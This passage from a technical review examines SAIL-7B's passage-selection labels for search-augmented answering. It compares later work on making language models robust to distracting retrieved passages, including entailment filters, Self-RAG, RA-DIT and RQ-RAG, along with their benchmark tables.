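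The group could have used Climate-FEVER to test SAIL-7B's labels directly, which would have been the first measurement of whether they are right. The dataset has 7,675 claim-sentence pairs, each with a human judgement. The group could have given SAIL-7B the five sentences for each claim and counted how often it called a sentence informative when people had found that it supported or refuted the claim. Since every sentence comes from Wikipedia, this would test relevance and not reliability, and the annotators' disagreements would limit its precision.

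### Does the answer depend on the result it names?

The paper concludes that SAIL improves "both the performance and transparency" of language models. It calls question answering and fact-checking "transparency-sensitive tasks", but on these tasks it measures only the accuracy of the final answer, which can be high even if the model is opaque.

The selection sequence identifies a search result by number, so the reader can open the page if the program displays the results with their links. LLaMA-7B-GPT4 has no equivalent. But the sequence covers the whole answer and doesn't connect individual statements to sources. In the warming example, SAIL-7B wrote that it would use the news story "and my knowledge". Its false statement that warming had been faster than predicted could have come from either, and the reader can't tell which.

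It's also unclear whether the named result affects the answer at all. The selection sequence can influence the text that follows, but the results labelled distracting stay in the prompt, and the model can still use them, or ignore all the search results and answer from memory. Luo and colleagues report no experiment on this.

One way to find out is to remove the named result and see what happens to the answer. Let r be the answer, D the full set of results and i the result that the model names, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. Two quantities are useful:

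drop = log p(r | D) − log p(r | D without i)

loss = log p(r | D) − log p(r | i alone).

If the answer rests on result i, removing that result should cause a large drop in the answer's probability, and keeping only that result should cause a loss close to zero. If both the drop and the loss are close to zero, the model would probably have given the same answer whichever results it had.

Chuang later led *SelfCite* (2025), which turned this idea into a training signal. The model cites particular sentences for each statement it makes. It earns a higher reward if removing those sentences makes the statement less probable, and if the statement stays probable when only those sentences are kept. This goes well beyond SAIL's selection sequence because it ties a citation to its effect on the model's output. It still can't establish that a source is reliable, since a model can depend heavily on a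 page that is wrong.

The group tested SAIL-7B on the same fact-checking claims with and without search, so it could have run a simpler check, with no new runs, by counting how many verdicts changed. Accuracy rose by only 1.9 points on average with search, but this is a net figure, so many verdicts could have changed in both directions. If few changed, the search results that SAIL-7B names are mostly not the reason for its verdicts.

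*Trust but Verify* uses FEVER and Climate-FEVER partly because both include evidence marked by people, which makes it possible to score a system's choice of evidence as well as its verdict. On the warming claim, SAIL-7B's verdict would have passed, but its choice of evidence would probably have failed.

SAIL-7B's main stated limitation is that it does not explain its labels, and Luo and colleagues planned to train larger models to do so. An explanation might have exposed the problem in the warming example, because it is hard to justify using a forecast about future thresholds to refute a claim about past warming without revealing the mismatch. But explanations would need testing too, since a model can give a plausible reason for a choice it made on other grounds.

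## Later experiments on ignoring distracting passages

Luo and colleagues report no experiment that separates the effect of training with search results from that of the labels. They would have needed a third model, trained on the same prompts and responses but without the labels. If it had matched SAIL-7B, the labels would have been useless, and any gain from the training would have come from practice with messy prompts. A fourth model, trained with randomly shuffled labels, would have tested whether the labels need to be correct. Neither model would have required more compute to train than SAIL-7B.

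Other groups have since tested similar ingredients on other models. Their results give a rough idea of what each one contributes.

### An entailment filter

The closest match is *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023), in which Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues sought a model that improves when a passage is relevant and gets no worse when it isn't. They used Llama-2-13B, a 2023 Meta model, on five sets of questions. For each question they supplied the top Google result from Wikipedia, a low-ranked result (ninth or so on average), or a "random" passage, which was the top result for another question.

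Bad passages could greatly reduce the untrained model's accuracy, depending on the worked examples in the prompt. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the model got 29.6 percent right with no passages. With a random passage, it got 28.2 percent if the worked examples contained no passages, but only 17.2 percent if each example came with a good one. The model had apparently learned from the examples to rely on the passage. SAIL's training data includes some irrelevant results, so it shouldn't encourage this reliance as strongly.

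Yoran and colleagues then added an entailment filter. Their classifier has 407 million parameters and was trained on MultiNLI, so it closely resembles the one that produced SAIL's labels. The language model answers twice, once with the passage and once without. The system keeps the answer that used the passage only if the classifier gives at least a 50 percent probability that the passage entails the question and answer together.

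The filter prevented nearly all the harm, bringing the 17.2 percent back up to 29.4, but it also threw away useful passages. On 2WikiMQA, whose questions take several steps, good passages had raised the same model's score from 32.0 to 51.6, and the filter cut it to 38.3, losing about two-thirds of the gain. The group read 25 cases per dataset in which the classifier gave a low score to a passage that had led to a correct answer. The classifier was wrong in about half of them. In many of the others, the passage helped without entailing the answer, probably because the model combined it with information learned in training.

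This matters for SAIL because its labels come from the same kind of score. SAIL's rule is less strict, since entailment only has to beat contradiction, but a looser cut-off doesn't help if the score is uninformative. The score was nearly uninformative on Natural Questions, where top-ranked passages improved accuracy by 11 points both when the entailment probability was below one third and when it was above two-thirds. It was more useful on 2WikiMQA, where the gains were 12 points in the low group and 55 in the high group, though the low group made up 83 percent of the cases. SAIL's classifier had one advantage, because it compared passages with a finished GPT-4 response, whereas the classifier in this experiment used Llama's own answer.

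### Training on good and bad passages without labels

The group's other remedy was fine-tuning. They trained a separate Llama-2-13B for each of three datasets, on 1,000 questions for Natural Questions and 500 or fewer for the other two. Each training prompt had a top result, a low-ranked one or a random one, with equal probability. The target output had no sentence about which passages were good. For comparison, they trained one version without passages and another with top results only.

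The table gives the average score over the three datasets, calculated from the group's results. The columns are the passages supplied in the test.

| Passages in training | None | Top result | Low-ranked | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 58.2 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| Top results only | – | 60.7 | 50.1 | 45.3 |
| Mixed | – | 60.9 | 50.5 | 48.4 |

Training on mixed passages beat training without passages by 2.4 to 2.7 points, whichever kind of passage the model got in the test. It beat training on top results alone by 3.2 points when the passages were random, but by only 0.2 and 0.4 points otherwise, differences that are within the variation between training runs. With random passages, the mixed model scored almost as well as a model that had no passages (48.4 against 48.7).

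So a model can learn to ignore irrelevant text from examples alone, without writing down which text is irrelevant. This makes it plausible that SAIL would have worked about as well without its selection sequences, but it doesn't settle the matter, because Yoran and colleagues never trained a version that labels the passages. Their task was also easier to learn from, because the answers were short and came from the datasets' answer keys, while SAIL imitates long GPT-4 responses.

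The table also shows that good passages helped more than this training did. A model that had never trained on passages still gained 9.5 points from good ones, and training with passages added at most another 2.7. SAIL's multiple-choice results were similar, in that models without such training already made good use of search.

SAIL's passages were all top-ranked search results, with no random ones added on purpose, so its mix also differs from this one. If most of those results were roughly on topic despite the crude queries, SAIL's training was closer to the "top results only" row, where training gave no protection against random passages.

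It is unclear how well such training carries over to new tasks. Yoran and colleagues trained another set of models on two datasets and tested them on two others. On Bamboogle, a set of about 120 questions, mixed training did best, scoring 64.7 against 57.4 for training without passages when both were given the top search results. On Fermi, a set of 286 estimation problems, it did slightly worse (29.2 against 31.3). Nearly all of SAIL's tests were on new tasks, since its training data consisted of general instructions.

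The group also compared its fine-tuned 13B model with Llama-2-70B, which was given only worked examples in its prompt. Given the top search results on Natural Questions, the smaller model scored 45.7 and the larger one 42.4. The group concluded that a model doesn't learn to use retrieval through size alone. That is true, but the 13B model fine-tuned without passages scored 42.8, so practice on the question format was enough to match the larger model. The same objection applies to SAIL-7B's wins over larger models.

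In *RA-DIT*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison with a much larger model, LLaMA-65B. They describe SAIL as the work most related to theirs. Unlike SAIL, RA-DIT also trains the retriever, and it puts each passage in a separate prompt and then combines the model's predictions. To isolate the effect of training the language model, the researchers tuned two copies on the same tasks, one with retrieved text and one without, and gave both the same untuned retriever.

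In RA-DIT's tests with ten passages and no worked examples, the copy trained on retrieved text averaged 51.0 over six tasks, and the other averaged 47.8. With five worked examples, the scores were almost equal (55.8 and 55.6). When neither copy had any passages, the one trained on retrieved text led by 4.1 points, more than with passages. SAIL-7B's lead over LLaMA-7B-GPT4 on the multiple-choice tests was also largest without search. Oddly, training a model to read passages helped most in both projects when it had none, and RA-DIT used no written labels.

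### Self-RAG's reflection tokens

*Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) makes the strongest case for written judgements. Its model writes special "reflection tokens" within its answer, usually after each sentence.

| Token | What it records | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | whether to fetch passages now | yes, no, continue with the last ones |
| IsRel | whether a passage is useful for the request | relevant, irrelevant |
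| IsSup | whether the passage supports what the model wrote | fully, partially, not at all |
| IsUse | how useful the whole answer is | 1 to 5 |

SAIL uses a single label for both relevance and agreement. Self-RAG labels them separately, and it labels support after the model has written the sentence. This avoids SAIL's problem of deciding which results fit an answer before the answer is written.

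The labels are also better sourced than SAIL's. GPT-4 judged several thousand examples for each type of token, and the group trained a smaller "critic" model to imitate those judgements and label the full training set. Asai and colleagues checked a small sample of GPT-4's judgements, 20 per type, and agreed with 95 percent of them on relevance and 90 percent on support. SAIL's labels had no such check. The critic matched GPT-4 on 80.2 percent of relevance judgements and 93.5 percent of support judgements.

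When the finished model answers, the tokens have a direct effect on the text. The model writes a candidate sentence for each passage and scores it as

score = p(y | x, d, earlier text) + 1.0 × s(IsRel) + 1.0 × s(IsSup) + 0.5 × s(IsUse),

where y is the sentence, x the request and d the passage. Each s is the probability of that token's best value, as a share of the total for all its values. The system keeps the two best candidates at each step and returns the best sequence at the end. A user who cares about citations can raise the weight on IsSup without any retraining. SAIL's labels have no such direct effect.

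To find out what the critic contributes, Asai and colleagues trained a version called "No Critic", with one retrieved passage in every prompt and no reflection tokens. They describe it as similar to SAIL, but it is closer to SAIL without its distinctive part, the selection sequences, which are also written judgements about passages. It also always uses one passage, while SAIL uses up to three. The ablation in *Self-RAG* used 50,000 training examples and three tests: PopQA (questions about obscure subjects), PubHealth, and 150 questions from ASQA, which need long answers.

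| Version | PopQA | PubHealth | ASQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Self-RAG | 45.5 | 73.5 | 32.1 |
| No Critic | 42.6 | 72.0 | 18.1 |
| No Retriever (no passages in training) | 43.6 | 67.8 | 31.0 |
| Full, but only the top passage in the test | 41.8 | 73.1 | 28.6 |

Dropping the reflection tokens lowered the scores by 2.9 and 1.5 points on the first two tests and by 14.0 on ASQA. With 150 questions, the standard error of the ASQA difference is at most about 5 points if the errors are independent, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper doesn't explain it. ASQA's questions are ambiguous and need several answers, and a model trained always to follow one passage may stop after giving the first one.

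These numbers don't measure what the labels taught the model, because removing the tokens also removes the step that picks the best of several candidates. In the last row, where the full model could use only the top passage, it scored 41.8 on PopQA, slightly below No Critic. The reflection tokens therefore seem to have helped on PopQA by letting the system choose among passages at the end, a step SAIL doesn't have. On ASQA, the full model kept most of its lead even with one passage, so the labels may have improved the model itself on that task.

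No Critic also did worse than No Retriever on two of the three tests. This fits poorly with Yoran and colleagues' finding that training on top results alone was better than training without passages unless the test passages were random. It suggests that simply adding passages to the prompts is not a reliable way to train a model to write long answers, which are what SAIL trains on. This result is the best support in these experiments for SAIL's decision to add labels, if any does support it.

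### Comparing SAIL's scores with later ones

*Self-RAG* and a later paper, *RQ-RAG*, both include SAIL-7B in their results tables, where it appears much weaker than competing models. Most of the gap has little to do with how the models handle distracting passages.

Asai and colleagues list SAIL at 69.2 percent on PubHealth among the systems that use retrieval, but SAIL scored 69.2 without search and 70.7 with it. The 7B version of Self-RAG scored 72.4, so its lead over SAIL with search is 1.7 points, not 3.2.

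In the table, Self-RAG scores 67.3 on ARC-Challenge and SAIL scores 48.4, a gap of 18.9 points. But Asai and colleagues also tuned Llama-2-7B on Self-RAG's instructions and answers without passages or reflection tokens, and gave it passages only at test time. This control scored 65.8, so about 17 of the 19 points appeared without any of Self-RAG's own ideas.

Llama 2 is newer than the LLaMA model behind SAIL-7B, which could account for some of the difference, but the training data probably matters more. Self-RAG's roughly 150,000 training examples include 2,147 questions from ARC-Easy, the easier part of the same science test, and 4,699 from OpenBookQA. When the Self-RAG group instead tuned Llama-2-7B on Alpaca's data, which has the same instructions as SAIL's, the model scored 48.0 with retrieval, almost the same as SAIL-7B.

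Chan, Xu and colleagues (2024) report in *RQ-RAG* that their model beat SAIL by about 20 points on average across three tests. Hongyin Luo, SAIL's first author, is a coauthor of the paper. RQ-RAG trains Llama-2-7B to improve its search queries by rewriting them, splitting them into simpler ones or clarifying their meaning. The model tries several queries and then picks among the answers. The table gives accuracy without retrieval, then with it.

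| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL-7B | 47.7 → 48.4 | 49.2 → 52.0 | 22.8 → 44.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 59.9 → 53.8 | 57.6 → 40.8 | 14.1 → 26.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, RQ-RAG's data without search steps | 62.0 → 51.5 | 64.0 → 50.2 | 20.5 → 45.0 |
| RQ-RAG, with retrieval | 68.3 | 79.4 | 57.1 |

RQ-RAG's training data includes questions from both ARC and OpenBookQA. The third row is a control trained on the same data without the searching, and even without retrieval it beats SAIL-7B by more than 14 points on each of these tests. PopQA has no training set, so it is the fairest comparison of the three, and RQ-RAG still has a large lead over SAIL there, at 13.1 points. The control with retrieval scored about the same as SAIL on PopQA, so most of that lead probably comes from better queries and repeated attempts.

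In the same table, retrieval lowered the control's score by 10.5 points on ARC-Challenge and 13.8 on OpenBookQA. Llama-2-7B-Chat also did worse on both with retrieval, while SAIL-7B did slightly better. This is much clearer evidence than SAIL's own multiple-choice tests provided that search results can mislead a model without the right training.

Another possible explanation is that models that already knew more had more correct answers to lose. In SAIL's own tests, DuckDuckGo results helped the weakest model most and slightly hurt the strongest. The two Llama 2 models in the table were stronger still and lost more than 11 points on average over ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA. SAIL-7B fits this pattern. Its starting accuracy is near the level where search stops helping, so its small gains may owe as much to that modest accuracy as to its training. The pattern is only rough because the two papers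 used different tests and prompts. Running SAIL's method on Llama 2 would show whether it holds.

RQ-RAG also tested a weakness in SAIL's training data, which is that GPT-4 wrote the target responses without search results. Chan and colleagues had ChatGPT write new answers from the retrieved text, then trained models on data that kept 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the original answers. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, the model trained only on new answers did best, and performance fell as the share of original answers rose. Two other multi-step datasets showed a similar pattern. Writing the target responses from the search results is probably the best-supported change one could make to SAIL.

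### Models that learn to search

From 2025, much of this work moved to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for good results. In Search-R1, an early example, the model writes its own queries while it reasons, reads the retrieved passages, and can search again before answering. Its reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, so training uses no entailment model or passage labels.

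This fixes some of SAIL's problems. A model gets no reward if it gives a wrong answer because it followed a misleading page, and it gets the full reward if it finds a fact missing from its memory, whereas SAIL rewards a good imitation of GPT-4 in both cases. But the method needs questions whose answers a program can check, and most of SAIL's open-ended instructions don't have such answers. It also gives the full reward to a model that reaches the right answer from a bad source, as SAIL-7B did with the warming claim.

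Distracting results could still mislead models that had learned to search, at least at first. SealQA, a 2025 benchmark, collects factual questions for which web searches return conflicting, noisy or unhelpful pages. At its release, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model with access to search, correctly answered fewer than one in five questions in the hardest set. That set consists of questions chosen because earlier chat models nearly always failed them, so a low score was to be expected. Several generations of stronger models have followed o3.
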